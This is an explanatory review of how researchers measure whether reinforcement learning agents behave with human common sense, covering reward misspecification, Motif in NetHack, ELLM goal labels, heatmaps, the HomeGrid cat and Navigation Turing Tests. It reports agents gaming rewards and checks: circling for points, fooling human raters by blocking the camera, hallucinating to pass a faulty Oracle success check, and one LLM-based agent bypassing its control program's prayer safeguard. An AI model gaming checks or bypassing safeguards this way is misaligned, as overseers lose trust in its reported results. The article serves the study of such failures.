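# Measuring whether reinforcement learning agents act in line with human common sense

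## What common sense means for a reinforcement learning agent, and why reward does not measure it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated workshop or a web browser, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward, without showing it the right actions. The agent can therefore find solutions that no person taught it, but it can also get high reward by doing things that an onlooker would call senseless. Measuring how far an agent's behaviour agrees with human common sense requires a measure other than reward, and researchers have not settled on one.

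### How an agent learns from reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the process as a loop. The agent receives an observation from the environment, such as the pixels on a screen. It then chooses an action using its policy, a rule that in current work is usually a neural network. The action changes the environment, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats. A reward function scores each step. This function may be a formula that a designer wrote or a model trained on people's judgements.

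The record of one run is a trajectory. In the notation of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) it is a list of states, actions and rewards:

τ = (s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …)

Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E is the average over all trajectories the policy might produce, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. When γ is close to 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

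A new policy acts more or less at random. Occasionally an action brings reward, and the learning algorithm changes the network to make similar actions more likely. With enough repetition, this can produce great skill. But the designer has to specify nearly everything they want through the reward function (the choice of training environment determines some of the rest), and they get no warning if they leave something out.

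### CoastRunners: a high score from senseless play

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and those points were the agent's reward. The trained agent steered its boat into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track, yet the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

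OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that points would reflect how well an agent raced. The score that failed here was therefore both the training signal and the measure of performance, and by that measure the burning boat was a better racer than a person.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, trace the circling to reward shaping, the practice of paying an agent small rewards on the way to a goal because the goal itself comes too rarely to learn from. Murphy has a footballing parallel: an agent that earns reward for contact with the ball may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again. There is a known way to shape without this risk. Give every state s a "potential" Φ(s), for instance how far the boat has come towards the finish, and let the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ be

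F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the simple case where γ is 1, the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero, because the boat loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The policy that was best without the extra rewards is also still the best with them. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat could keep gaining reward by circling, because the targets gave new rewards on every lap.

A better reward formula might well have fixed this boat's behaviour, and there is some support in principle for the idea that a good enough formula could make reward a measure of common sense. The "reward hypothesis", which Murphy discusses, holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) adds that if some behaviour avoids the faults the user worries about,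 there is a reward function that makes that behaviour optimal.

It is hard to know whether one has found that function, because an agent's reward can climb steadily through training whether its reward function is right or faulty. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise the return under one while lowering it under the other. It proves that if the agent may adopt any policy, including those that choose partly at random, two reward functions that really differ are unhackable only when one of them is constant, meaning that it gives the same reward whatever the agent does. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the set of available policies is small enough, for example when it is finite. Outside such restricted cases, a rising score does not guarantee that the agent's behavior is improving by any other measure.

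An agent can also exploit a reward that comes from human judgement instead of a formula. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was rewarded by human evaluators who watched it try to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators.

An agent can also act sensibly and earn a low reward. For example, a boat in a race might steer for the finish line, give way to the other boats and come in last with a poor score.

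### Three things that "common sense" can mean

Common sense has been a goal of artificial intelligence almost from the start. John McCarthy presented a paper on it at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to a report he and Minsky wrote soon afterwards. The published version, *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), proposed the "advice taker", a program that would store facts as sentences in formal logic and improve when told something new. By McCarthy's definition, a program shows common sense when it can work out, without help, enough of the "immediate consequences" of its existing knowledge and of any new facts that people give it. In his example, a person at a desk wants to be at the airport, and the program should conclude that the person must walk to the car. At the symposium, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that this hardly followed, since a taxi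 might be cheaper.

McCarthy's definition of common sense is hard to apply to a reinforcement learning agent. He held that a program can learn only what somebody could also tell it, but most of the agents discussed here receive only observations and a numerical reward, not sentences. Their networks also contain no list of statements that a researcher could check for missing conclusions, so researchers have to study behaviour instead. In this setting, common sense means what people expect nearly everyone to know already, and a study of behaviour may try to measure any of three parts of it.

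One part of common sense is knowledge of how the world works, such as that a key opens a door or that a cup falls when its owner lets go. An agent that carries the key but keeps bumping into the locked door lacks this knowledge. *Intrinsic Motivation Driven Intuitive Physics Learning using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from the already familiar observation that people play an Atari game competently after a couple of hours, while agents needed hundreds of hours of training to reach the same level. People start with knowledge about objects that the agents had to learn from scratch.

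The CoastRunners agent timed its turns to the moment when the targets reappeared, which takes a good understanding of how the game behaves, but it did not grasp what the task is for. In their OpenAI post, Clark and Amodei suggested training on many similar games and inferring from them a "common sense" reward function, which would put finishing first because races usually have a finish. They also noted that an agent trained on games where leaving the road does little harm might keep doing so where it does serious harm. Agents show the same gap in Kangaroo, an Atari game in which the player has to rescue a kangaroo's child. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents prioritize killing enemies over the rescue, and it disputes the common assumption that a human-level score implies human-like reasoning.

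Common sense also includes shared norms of conduct, such as waiting your turn and not taking what belongs to someone else. An agent can understand doors and keys, know exactly what its user wants, and still shove people aside to get it. People agree least about these norms. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) stresses that people hold competing conceptions of value. Even on plainer matters, people disagree about what counts as common sense.

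### Why human-likeness is something else

Many studies measure how closely an agent's behaviour resembles that of people, which is different from measuring whether the agent acts in line with common sense.

Acting like a human is different from acting with common sense. A tired shopper who walks past the milk, goes back for it, forgets the bread and then stands in the slowest queue looking at a phone is behaving in a very human way, but not a sensible one. A robot that sorts the list by shelf and collects everything in one pass does the errand well, even though people don't shop that way. The robot could still fail in separate ways. It might search for frozen peas among the tins, which shows a lack of knowledge about the world. It might return with an empty bag because the listed brands had sold out, which misses the point of the errand. Or it might push to the front of the queue, which breaks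 a social norm. A test of human-likeness would penalize the robot for its efficient route and could easily miss the empty bag.

Leike and colleagues write that no human would have recommended Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its match against Lee Sedol, and that the move turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm flipped the red block over instead, because its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face. Both the brilliant move and the useless flip surprised people, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to tell such cases apart. The difference depends on what the people involved wanted, which a measure of resemblance to human play does not capture.

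Human-likeness is hard to define even on its own. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks which humans an agent should resemble, and suggests avoiding the question with a "negative definition", which leaves open what counts as human-like and rules out behavior that everyone finds unnatural, such as shaking the camera rapidly, spinning aimlessly or repeating small movements without getting anywhere. Human-likeness and common sense probably overlap most here, since aimless spinning looks both inhuman and pointless. The overlap shrinks as agents become more competent. An agent that has stopped spinning may be sensible but superhumanly efficient, or it may move as smoothly as a human while doing something pointless, such as circling a lagoon.

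### What a good measure would need

Researchers cannot measure an agent's common sense directly, so every study uses a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for common sense. For example, how often an agent walks into walls can serve as a proxy for its knowledge of the world.

A measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is meant to measure. A count of collisions has little validity as a measure of common sense if an agent that never moves gets the best score. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when it is repeated or when a different person does the judging. If two people watch the same video of an agent, and one rates its common sense 9 out of 10 while the other rates it 2, their ratings are unreliable.

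A measure can have reliability or validity without much of the other. The points in CoastRunners were perfectly reliable, because the same trajectory always earned the same total, but they were close to worthless as a measure of racing. Reliability is much easier to demonstrate, because one only has to repeat the measurement and compare the results. Validity has to be argued for, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists what such an argument can draw on: whether the measure covers the whole concept or only the convenient part, whether it agrees with some outside criterion, and whether it rises and falls with other measures of the same thing but not with measures of something unrelated. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on context, so a measure that works for a maze may be poor for a kitchen.

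Measures of common sense are especially prone to two faults. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which is about how AI tools affect people's work, names both. "Construct underrepresentation" means that the measure covers only part of the concept, as when a test of common sense checks whether agents use keys but not whether they finish the task. "Construct-irrelevant variance" means that something unrelated to the concept affects the score, as when a viewer prefers one video because the motion is smoother.

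Averaging an agent's knowledge of the world, grasp of the task and norms of conduct into one number would hide which of them was missing. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents built on language models. Researchers in that field had treated automatic scores, verdicts from language models and checks of the agent's record as interchangeable measures of a single "success". The paper separates whether the agent handled the task, whether it kept to the rules, and whether its decision to commit to an action was right, and notes that one evaluator may track these very differently. The three parts of common sense could also vary separately, so that an agent has one without the others.

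### Many names and no standard

Researchers use the term "common sense" inconsistently, and often use other terms instead. Some appeal to human intuition, as in the work on Motif, a method that trains an agent on a language model's preferences. Others write about normativity, meaning agreement with social norms. Leike and colleagues use "alignment" to mean behaviour that follows the user's intentions. "Human-likeness" is perhaps the most popular label, and it covers quite different procedures.

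Two papers report a human-likeness score but measure almost entirely different things. *Story Shaping* (2023) trained agents on text games that rewarded only winning, then tested them in versions that gave extra points for reaching certain states. In the game *9:05*, for example, an agent got two points for eating a pop-tart in the kitchen. The paper called the total a human-likeness score and took a higher value as a sign of more "commonsense and social norm knowledge". People do eat breakfast in the kitchen, but the total doesn't distinguish knowledge of the world from respect for a norm or mere resemblance to human behavior, and the designers chose in advance which states would count. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) instead uses a language model to score naturalness, logical coherence and fit with a given personality from 0 to 100, and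 averages the three.

No measure of common sense in reinforcement learning agents appears to have become standard. The closest thing to a shared procedure is a survey from *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), in which people first pick out the human from pairs of video clips and then choose the more human-like clip of each pair. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) closely follows that protocol with 22 evaluators. This reuse makes results easier to compare, but it is weak evidence of wider adoption because the later paper extends the earlier method. The survey also measures only human-likeness. The lack of a standard is perhaps unsurprising, since the word "agent" has no standard definition either (Lassiter and Bent, *Defining AI Agents*, 2026).

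There is no standard measure, so researchers use several kinds of evidence. They count revealing events in an agent's behaviour and map where it goes. They show people videos and ask which one a person is controlling, or which behaviour is better. They compute the distance between an agent's trajectories and recorded human play, alter the task to find out what the agent has learned, and use language and vision models to score its behaviour. A few have tried to define common sense formally.

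## Researchers' own counts and pictures of behaviour

The simplest way to measure an agent's common sense is to decide what a sensible agent would do in some situation, then count how often the trained agent does it. The researchers who trained the agent usually make that decision themselves. They don't need a panel of judges or recordings of human play, and a program can do the counting over thousands of trajectories. Many papers add pictures, such as screenshots, short videos or maps of where the agent went. The researchers choose which behaviour counts as sensible and which runs to show, so both the counts and the pictures depend on their judgement.

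### Motif: a reward made from a language model's preferences

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) relied on several of their own counts of the agent's behaviour. They used a language model to produce the agent's reward because language models have learned from text much of the everyday knowledge that a new agent lacks, such as what keys are for.

Their test bed was NetHack, a video game from 1987 in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and has to bring back an amulet from the bottom level. The game prints a short message, such as "The door opens.", on 10 to 20 percent of its screens. Motif works on these messages in three stages:

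1. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, compares messages from recorded games two at a time and picks the one that fits good play better, or neither. The recordings come from another agent at many points in its training, so they include clumsy play as well as skilled play.
2. A small neural network learns to give every message a number, with higher numbers for the messages that Llama 2 preferred. (The same formula can turn people's preferences into a reward, as a later section explains.)
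3. A new agent trains on these numbers, either alone or added to the game's own reward.

Between the second and third stages the team adjusts the numbers. If r(m) is the network's number for message m, the agent receives

R(m) = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) is at least ε, and 0 otherwise

N(m) is how often the message has come up in the current game, and ε is a threshold, which the team set at the median. A message that comes up a second time therefore earns an eighth of the reward it earned the first time. Without this discount, the agents fell into endless loops. Llama 2 encouraged them to go after weapons and armour, which is standard advice for NetHack players, but this version of the game gave them no action for using such objects, so following a sensible preference could still lead to pointless behaviour.

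Agents trained on Motif's reward alone got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. However, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) notes that NetHack's score does not always follow progress towards winning, and mainly uses a scale of progress based on human games instead. Klissarov and colleagues also compared their agents on several other measures. The agent trained on the game's reward rushed down into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, before it was strong enough to fight them. Motif's agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. An agent trained on both rewards died sooner than Motif's agent but collected more gold and points.

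The team describes the Motif agent's behaviour as closer to a human player's. This is their own interpretation, since they compared the agent only with other agents. It is plausible, but long survival is an ambiguous sign of good sense in a game whose goal is at the bottom of a dungeon.

### Counting dead pets

The paper reports how often agents killed their pet in NetHack. Players start the game with a kitten or a little dog, which fights monsters and picks up objects. Killing the pet earns the agent points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill for points. Agents trained on the game's reward killed their pet 99.4% of the time (±0.63), and agents trained on Motif's reward did so 33.4% of the time (±25.14).

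The averages are far apart, but Motif's ± is very large. The paper's main performance results give standard deviations across ten training runs. If the pet figures are reported the same way, one standard deviation around Motif's average runs from about 8% to 59%, so some of the trained agents probably spared the pet nearly every time, while others killed it in at least half of their games. The training runs differed only in the random numbers used at the start.

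*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running such experiments, points out that a single algorithm in a single environment can produce very different behaviour from one random seed to the next. A confidence interval around the average does not show this variation, because it describes how precisely the average is known. The guide recommends plotting individual runs or giving a tolerance interval, a range meant to contain a stated share of the agents. For the pet, a list of each trained agent's killing rate would have fitted on one line.

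It is also unclear what the count measures. Klissarov and colleagues write that killing the pet is "not intuitive for most humans", who would not do it unless the game forced them to. They are probably right, but they report no survey of players or anyone else. The count also cannot show whether a player spares the pet because hurting a companion breaks a norm of conduct or because losing a useful fighter is bad strategy.

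The comparison also doesn't establish that Motif's reward "captures this intuition", as the team puts it. The game's reward encourages the agent to kill the pet, and Motif's reward may simply not do so. Messages about kicking a kitten ranked near the bottom of the learned list, but so did the harmless message that the player had swapped places with the kitten. The threshold also turns the lowest values into zeros, so the agent lost no reward by kicking the kitten. A useful control would have been an agent trained on a reward unrelated to pets. If that agent also killed its pet about a third of the time, the language model's common sense would explain little of the difference.

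The language model's preferences also follow its instructions closely. When the team asked for agents that engage in combat, the reward began to favour attacking the pet.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

In another NetHack task, the agent must find the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The agent receives a reward of 50 only when it stands near the Oracle, which makes the task extremely hard to learn by trial and error. No earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. With Motif's reward added to the task's reward, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time.

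When Klissarov and colleagues looked at what the agent was doing, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. Stay alive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold, a particular kind of monster, turns up.
2. Kill the yellow mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. Find another monster and avoid attacking it, even if it attacks first.
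4. Survive until the hallucination makes that monster look like the Oracle.

The program that checked for success only looked for a nearby character with the Oracle's appearance, so it declared the task complete.

A reader who saw only the 30% success rate would have concluded that the agent could fight its way through several levels of a dungeon. The trick also took considerable skill and knowledge of the game, much like the CoastRunners agent's timing. A count of monsters killed or turns survived would have made the agent look good. The depth it reached would have exposed the problem, but only to someone who checked it, and the success rate seemed to make that unnecessary.

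The team then corrected the task so that success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating, and called this version "oracle-sober". Motif's agent could still solve it when trained on both rewards, though less often than the original version. So the method did help with the intended task, but less than the original figure suggested.

The team also reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much. With the new wording, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. A researcher who had started with this wording might never have discovered that the task was broken. The two wordings made no significant difference on the task of maximizing the game score, so a researcher who compared them only on that task would have thought them interchangeable.

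Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases where two rewards each produce aligned behaviour when optimized separately but misaligned behaviour when an agent optimizes their sum. The agent trained only on the task's reward never found the trick, and the one trained only on Motif's reward mostly behaved in ways the team considered sensible.

This description may be too generous to the task's reward. An agent trained on that reward alone made no meaningful progress, whether by cheating or not, so its failure to cheat is little evidence that the reward was sound. The check for success may have been faulty all along, with Motif producing the first agent skilled enough to exploit it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) lean towards this explanation in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning. They put the success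 rate at 40%, higher than the original paper did, and stress that earlier algorithms had missed the exploit and that better exploration can uncover loopholes in any environment.

Skill probably does not fully explain whether an agent uses the trick either. The agent with the reworded instructions was skilled enough to descend the dungeon but did not use it. The solution an agent finds seems to depend on small details of the reward that guides its exploration, and perhaps on luck.

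*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor to Motif that gathers the language model's judgements while the agent is training. The researchers kept the original, broken Oracle task among their benchmarks for completeness and noted the known exploit. That lets them compare success rates with Motif's, but a higher rate could mean either that the agent explores better or that it uses the exploit more reliably by eating yellow molds.

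### Labelling goals as against common sense

Researchers can judge the goals an agent pursues instead of counting what it does. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) did this for a method called ELLM. A language model suggests goals based on a description of the agent's surroundings. The agent gets a reward when a description of its latest action is close enough in meaning to one of the suggestions.

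The researchers tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, after changing the controls so that the agent could attempt nonsensical actions. The original game has one all-purpose action, which attacks when the agent faces a zombie and eats when it faces a plant. The modified game has 260 combinations of verbs and nouns, including "drink furnace".

The team sorted the suggested goals into four groups. Good goals make sense and are achievable in the current situation. Some goals are wrong for the situation, such as mining stone without a pickaxe. Others go against common sense, such as "make diamond" or "attack plant". The rest are impossible under the game's rules. The table gives the share of goals in each group for the main prompt and for an alternative prompt with fewer examples and longer instructions.

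| Kind of goal | Suggested, main prompt | Rewarded, main prompt | Suggested, alternative prompt | Rewarded, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Wrong for the situation | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

The 32.4% is the share of goals that went against common sense among those for which the agent received a reward. It does not measure how many of all the suggestions were senseless or how much time the agent spent on nonsense. Du and colleagues explain that an agent can never complete an impossible goal and can rarely complete one that is wrong for the situation, so those two groups nearly vanish from the rewarded goals and the remaining groups make up a larger share.

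That accounts for only part of the increase. If the agent had completed good goals and senseless goals at the same rate, the senseless ones would have made up 16.4 / (16.4 + 64.9), or about 20% of the rewards. They made up 32.4%, so the agent must have collected rewards for senseless goals more readily. This is probably because they are easy. To earn the reward, the agent only has to attempt the action in front of the right object, and standing on a lawn to "mine grass" takes little skill.

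The shares also depend on whether repeated suggestions are counted. According to the paper's appendix, the seven example actions in the main prompt make up 7 of the 15 good actions suggested and 7 of the 51 actions suggested overall. These totals must count each different action once. Counted this way, only 29% of the suggested actions were good, compared with 64.9% in the table, and nearly half of the good ones were already in the prompt. Both percentages are correct, and they differ because the language model often repeated its good suggestions but made many different bad ones, each only rarely.

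With the alternative prompt, more than half of the rewards were for goals that went against common sense. Yet the agent unlocked about as many useful achievements per episode in training as with the other prompt. An agent can apparently be rewarded often for senseless goals and still learn useful ones, so achievement counts and common-sense labels are poor guides to each other.

Deciding what goes against common sense also takes judgement. The appendix explains the label by example and gives no rate of agreement between labellers. Some cases are debatable. For instance, "mine grass" counts as against common sense, while the main prompt gives "chop grass" as an example of a good suggestion. A player of the game would know the difference, but that difference is more a convention about verbs than common knowledge about grass.

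The same paper uses an outside standard for one test, Housekeep, in which a simulated robot tidies a house and a survey of ordinary people determines the correct place for each object. Across four tasks, the language model recognized between 50% and 87.5% of the correct places. But some of its mistakes seemed reasonable to Du and colleagues, such as putting a vase on the living room table. They suggest that the people surveyed had probably disagreed among themselves. If so, a score below 100% partly reflects human disagreement, which the researchers could not have discovered from their own labels alone.

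### Maps of a thousand runs

Researchers have to know in advance what to label or count, but a picture of many trajectories can show them behaviour they had not thought to look for.

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, trained an agent to play part of Bleeding Edge, a team-based video game. The player starts at one of four points on an island and has to run to one of three jump pads, which launch them to different parts of the main map. Human players use all three pads, but the researchers wanted an agent that always went to one particular pad. They began with an agent trained to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded human play, then trained it further on 300 selected runs, and finally trained it to prefer the chosen pad.

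The researchers drew a heatmap for each stage, showing the paths of 1,000 runs over a view of the island. The first agent's paths wander widely, and some never reach a pad. After the second stage the paths are more direct but still spread over all three pads, and by the end they converge on the chosen one. The counts are consistent with the heatmaps, as the first agent reached a pad in 56% of its runs and the second in 89%.

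A heatmap of 1,000 runs is much harder to manipulate than a single video, because one lucky run barely changes it. But it adds up the agent's positions and discards their order, so crossing a bridge once in each of ten runs looks the same as pacing back and forth on it in a single run. It also mixes runs that began in different places.

The second problem mattered. The team could easily train the agent to go left, but its success rate at going right stalled at around 40% after a day of training, although the two tasks looked equally hard. The researchers then plotted only the second-stage agent's successful paths, coloured by whether they ended at the left or right pad. Paths to the left pad came fairly evenly from all four starting points, but only 1% of paths to the right pad came from the starting points on the right. So in the half of its runs that began on the right, the agent almost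 never reached the right pad and had almost no successes to learn from. To test this explanation, the team instead trained the original imitation agent, which had not gone through the second stage. It learned the two directions more evenly, though with a lower final success rate.

Jelley and colleagues used the picture well. The plot suggested an explanation, which they made precise with a count and checked with a further experiment. The study is more limited as evidence of common sense. The researchers set the preferences with a rule that ranked the chosen pad above the other pads, any pad above none, and shorter runs above longer ones. No human judged the behaviour, and going to the left pad is no more sensible than going to the right. The heatmaps show that the agent came to do what its designers wanted, which is only one part of common sense and an easy one to satisfy when the designers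 want something this simple.

### Ten episodes out of ten thousand

Whittingham's *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values* used a setting with an obvious moral element, a modified version of the small simulated house HomeGrid. A robot has to reach a piece of fruit, and a cat sits somewhere between them. The cat dies if the robot moves over it. The first agent received a reward only for reaching the fruit quickly. For the second, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the robot's actions in 10,000 recorded episodes aligned with human values. The question did not mention the cat. A smaller network learned to predict these judgements, and its predictions supplied part of the second agent's reward.

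| | First agent | After two rounds of training with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cat survives | 37.6% | 96.9% |
| Robot finds the fruit | 99.0% | 94.1% |
| Average length of episode | 11.5 steps | 17.2 steps |

These figures come from 10,000 episodes per agent. The first two are useful together because a robot that never moved would always spare the cat. They show that the final agent both found the fruit and spared the cat in at least 91% of episodes, while the first agent did both in at most 37.6%.

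The counts come from the simulation itself, so they do not depend on how accurately the language model interprets images. This matters because GPT-4o-mini approved of the robot's behaviour in 188 of the 6,240 recorded episodes in which the cat died, often because it mistook the bloodstain for a spill the robot was cleaning up.

Whittingham also shows animations of both agents and states that they are the first 10 episodes of the 10,000, which is better practice than showing ten unexplained clips. Ten clips are enough to tell these two agents apart, since the first kills the cat more often than not, but too few to judge whether the second is safe. If the cat survives 96.9% of the second agent's episodes, there is about a 73% chance (0.969^10) that ten random episodes contain no death and make the agent look harmless. A viewer would need to watch 96 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing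 it kill the cat at least once.

Whittingham also describes a "hesitation" in the clips, in which the robot seems to try to avoid going near the cat at all, and points to one of the ten episodes as an example. The counts do not confirm this, because the longer average episode would also fit a robot that simply walks around the cat. How often the robot hesitates is unknown, and the clips do not show whether it is avoiding the cat or has learned an awkward route.

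### How selection misleads, and what guards against it

If Whittingham had picked the clips by hand, they could have misrepresented both agents even though every clip was genuine. The first agent spared the cat in about 3,760 of its 10,000 episodes, enough for a film in which it never does any harm. The final agent killed the cat in about 310 episodes, enough for a long film showing only killings. The same problem arises when researchers choose clips for outside judges, because the judges can only rate what they see.

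This can happen without any intent to deceive, because authors may pick a clip that illustrates a point clearly, and a clear illustration is often untypical. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) has an example from NetHack, with an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 5.5. Praying in NetHack heals a character who is in serious trouble and has not prayed recently. The agent's control program refuses risky prayers, but the agent can bypass it by sending keystrokes directly. One set of screens shows an early version of the agent doing so and dying with a score of 576. Another shows a later version waiting until the program allows the prayer, recovering fully and going on to score 25,822. According to the caption, later agents still sometimes bypass the check and die while praying, so a count would be needed to show that the later agent usually prays as sensibly as it does in these screens.

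Researchers also introduce selection when they choose which version of an agent to evaluate. Training saves a series of checkpoints, and the one that scores best may do so partly by luck. *CuraEval* (2026), a study of how to choose training data for robots, first scored each method by its best checkpoint, with 50 runs per checkpoint. Training only on selected demonstrations appeared to raise success on one task from 76.7% to 86.7%. When the team evaluated the final checkpoint with 200 runs, success was 80.5% with the full data and 79.5% with the selected data. A second type of policy showed the same reversal. The number of runs, the choice of checkpoint and the random seed all changed at once, so the results don't show which of them created the apparent gain. Since a ten-point difference in success rate can disappear in this way, a difference between two videos deserves even less trust.

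The most basic safeguard is to decide how to select results before looking at the runs. *CuraEval* recommends choosing an endpoint or a rule for averaging in advance, or else testing the chosen checkpoint again on new runs. For clips, the equivalent is to show the first ten or a random ten and state how many there were in total. Showing the first ten is a good rule only if researchers run the evaluation once, because otherwise they could restart it with new seeds until the first ten look good.

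A random sample, however, will usually miss rare failures. Authors can deal with this by sampling successes and failures separately and giving the true share of each. In HomeGrid, a reader would learn more about the final agent from five random episodes in which the cat lives and five in which it dies, labelled 96.9% and 3.1%, than from ten random episodes in which probably nothing goes wrong.

Starting conditions need the same care, since an agent looks more competent when its task happens to be easy. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which a two-armed robot has to put an energy bar on a tray. The researchers set up ten starting arrangements and used an image overlay to reproduce each one closely. They ran each of the two policies being compared twice from every arrangement. The person who scored the runs had no part in training the policies and did not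 know which one was running. These precautions make it harder for evaluators to favour their own agent, but evaluators still have to decide what counts as sensible behaviour.

None of these rules would have exposed the hallucinating NetHack agent if nobody had looked at its runs. *Rollout Cards* (2026) therefore proposes that researchers publish the records of their runs, along with the rule used to score them. Other people can then ask questions the researchers did not think of, such as how deep in the dungeon the agent was when it met the Oracle.

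## Asking people whether a video shows a person or an agent

Researchers who count sensible behaviour themselves may be wrong about what other people would call sensible. Some therefore use outside judges. They show a judge two short videos of the same task, one with a person in control and one with a trained agent, and ask which shows the person. The agent's pass rate is the share of trials in which judges pick its video.

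The idea comes from Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950, in which a judge can ask a person and a machine any question and has to work out which is which. Someone judging videos can only watch, which makes the test easier to run and probably easier to pass.

Judges sometimes mistake real people for machines, and showing the videos in pairs accounts for this. Whenever a judge picks the agent as the human, the judge also rejects the person. If an agent's pass rate is 43%, the person's is therefore 57%, and 50% means that judges cannot tell them apart. If judges instead saw one video at a time and called real people human 80% of the time, an agent would have to reach 80% to match them.

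### The Navigation Turing Test

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) applied this design to how agents move through a three-dimensional video game. The player starts on an island, jumps to the main map and runs to a target, which appears in one of 16 places. Seven players, from casual to advanced, recorded 140 runs.

The team also trained two agents on the task. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, including its own position and the direction and distance of the target. The "hybrid" agent received the same numbers and a 32-by-32-pixel image showing how far away things were. The team expected the hybrid agent to look more human because its information was closer to what a player sees. Both agents earned reward for approaching and reaching the target and lost reward for each step and for falling off the map. Both learned to reach the target reliably.

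Before showing the videos, the researchers cut the last one to three seconds of the human recordings, because the players had to end each recording by hand and stood still while they did it. Without this cut, judges could have recognized people by the pause at the end.

Sixty colleagues each judged ten pairs of videos. Six pairs showed a person and an agent, and four showed the two agents. Thirty judges compared people with the hybrid agent and picked the person 84% of the time. The other thirty compared people with the symbolic agent and picked the person 77% of the time. The agents therefore passed as human 16% and 23% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, even though both were good at the task.

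When judges compared the two agents directly, they tended to call the hybrid agent more human-like, as the team had predicted. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the hybrid agent was also easier to tell from a person. The two groups of judges were different people watching different pairs, which may explain it. The groups also differed on the direct comparison, where judges who had compared people with the hybrid agent favoured it over the symbolic agent 78% of the time, and judges who had compared people with the symbolic agent did so 62% of the time. The team had matched the characteristics of the videos, and suggests that the other videos a judge sees may affect the judgement. If so, an agent's human-likeness score depends partly on which other videos are in the survey.

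### Six classifiers in place of the judges

A researcher who changes an agent every day cannot recruit a new panel of judges every day. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained six classifiers, programs that label a run as human or agent. They labelled the training data, 100 human runs and 198 agent runs, by who had produced each run, not by the judges' opinions. They wanted to know whether classifiers that learn to spot agents also agree with people about how human an agent looks.

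The six classifiers differed mainly in their input. Two used the character's successive positions, and two used frames from the video. In each pair, one classifier treated every moment separately and the other took the order of moments into account. The fifth used a top-down drawing of the character's path. The sixth used a "barcode", a single image made by squeezing each video frame into one line and stacking the lines.

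The team tested the classifiers on the pairs the judges had watched. The table also gives the rank correlation between how strongly the judges favoured a video and how strongly the classifier did. It is 1 if the two rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Input to the classifier | Picks the person over an agent | Agrees with most judges on two agents | Rank correlation with judges on two agents |
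|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, separately | 85.0% | 47.5% | −0.24 |
| Positions, in order | 85.0% | 40.0% | −0.25 |
| Video frames, separately | 63.3% | 22.5% | −0.17 |
| Video frames, in order | 76.7% | 42.5% | −0.06 |
| Path from above | 58.3% | 52.5% | −0.09 |
| Barcode | 71.7% | 47.5% | −0.10 |

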